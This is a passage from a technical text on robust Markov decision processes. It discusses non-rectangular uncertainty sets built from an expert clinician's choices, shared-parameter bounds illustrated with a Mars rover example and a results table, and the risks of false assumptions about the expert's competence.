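If the set has dents, the best policy may also need to remember the past. Suppose one of two treatments always works and the other never does, nobody knows which, and each success earns 1. In Grand-Clément's version, a reward is possible only at every second step. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past tosses a coin every time and guarantees an expected discounted reward of about 2.4. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first treatment, then remembers which one works, guarantees about 4.3. The usual methods would miss this policy because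 they look for one fixed rule per state.

An expert's choices generally produce sets with both problems. Because action values depend on later states, each inequality can link the dynamics of every state the patient might reach. Ignoring these links can lead the planner astray, as in the two-stage version of a₂, which is worth 8.1xy if its stages succeed with probabilities x and y. Suppose this time that an optimal clinician prefers this treatment to a₁, but nobody recorded the results. Then 8.1xy is at least 6.3, so xy is at least 0.78.

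Either x or y could be as low as 0.78, but not both at once. A planner that treats each state separately lets the adversary choose 0.78 for both, which makes a₂ worth only 4.9. It therefore recommends a₁, the treatment the clinician rejected. The calculation is still safe, since a₂ is worth at least 4.9, but it ignores what the clinician's choice revealed, which is that x and y can't both be that low.

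Holding the state values fixed, a shortcut that suits a fully optimal expert, avoids both problems. Each inequality then involves the dynamics of only one state, so the set is rectangular and convex, and the standard methods apply.

Another way to preserve the links is to sample whole models, as Benac and colleagues do, and judge each policy by its results across the sample. This gives no strict guarantee, because the worst of 5,000 samples may be much better than the true worst case. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case analysis as too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and describes methods that instead plan for an average over all or part of the set.

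### Bounds that share parameters

Links between states also arise in ordinary outcome data. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) names shared parameters as a natural source. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses such links to get tighter bounds from the same records. In one of its examples, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable channels. The chance that a command arrives is a weighted sum of the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. The analyst knows the weights at every position but not the reliabilities.

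Suppose the records show that the chance at one position, 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, is between 0.7 and 0.8, and that the chance at another, 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂, is between 0.85 and 0.9. At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the chance is 0.1θ₁ + 0.9θ₂. This equals twice the first chance minus the second, so it is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the positions were treated as unrelated, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

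The resulting set is not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it until it is. In the tightest version, the adversary can pick different reliabilities for each position and action, as long as each pick fits all the data. A faster version calculates the highest and lowest value of each distinct formula, such as 0.1θ₁ + 0.9θ₂, and treats these ranges as unrelated. Both versions contain the original set, so a guarantee that holds for either one also holds for the real system.

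The table compares the faster version with ordinary intervals on the smallest instance of each of three problems. Both methods used the same 100,000 simulated runs, and each produced a set of models that contains the true one with at least 99.9 per cent confidence. Each range gives the method's bounds on the performance of the true best policy.

| | Ordinary intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
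| Mars rover: probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft: probability of success | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game: expected reward | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

For the rover, the extra calculation raised the running time only from 92 to 115 seconds, while the tightest version did not finish within two hours. The faster version also ran out of time on one problem, which had 185,209 distinct formulas.

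These are large improvements, but the approach may transfer poorly to expert choices. The rover's data limit the same few parameters from many directions, so each formula has a narrow range of its own and treating the positions separately loses little. A clinician's choice may limit only one combination of many unknowns. In the two-stage example, treating the states separately lost all the benefit of the choice. The analyst must also know how each probability depends on the parameters, and nobody knows this for the effects of a drug on 36 types of patient.

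If the assumed formulas are wrong, the shared-parameter set may be empty. When the formulas are correct and the confidence level is 99.9 per cent, an empty set occurs in at most one dataset in a thousand, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat it as evidence against the formulas and return to the ordinary intervals. An analyst who found a conflict when using expert choices could likewise return to the counts, but would have no such error rate for judging the conflict.

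### When the worst case is not in the set

Worst-case planning protects the hospital only if the true model is in the set. In an exercise, Grand-Clément states that the policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with a probability no lower than the probability that the set contains the true model. That second probability is 99.9 per cent for the rover, but it is unknown for a set based on a clinician's choices because it depends on whether the clinician was competent.

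A false constraint can lead an analyst who follows a cautious rule to choose the more dangerous treatment. If the analyst assumes that the colleague who always gives a₂ chooses within 1.8 of the best, p₂ must be between 0.5 and 0.7. At k = 3, a₂ then seems to be worth at least 4.5, so the analyst gives it instead of a₁, which is worth 3.3. But if the colleague gives a₂ out of habit and p₂ is really 0.2, a₂ is worth 1.8, and the patients would have done better with a₁. Without the colleague's choices, the analyst would have given them a₁ under the same rule of picking the highest worst-case value.

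The analyst cannot see this in the calculation, where the set's worst case even looks better. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stricter assumption about the expert never increases the loss the analyst can measure, but may increase the error the analyst cannot measure. In the ward, requiring unused treatments to be worse by a gap of 2.7 lowers the highest possible p₂ from 0.7 to 0.4. At k = 3, this cuts the worst-case loss of giving a₁ from 3 to 0.3 without any new records.

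The analyst can at least work out how much the decision depends on the clinician's competence. If the clinician's refusal of a₂ was only within ε of the best choice, giving a₁ at k = 3 could lose up to 3 + ε, while giving a₂ could still lose 3.3. In the worst case, a₁ therefore loses less only if ε is below 0.3, which is a small margin for error. At k = 1, a₁ is the better choice even if the refusal is uninformative, since a₁ could then lose 3.7 and a₂ could lose 5.3. For an analyst who minimises the worst-case loss, the refusal changes the decision only when k is between 1.8 and 3.15.
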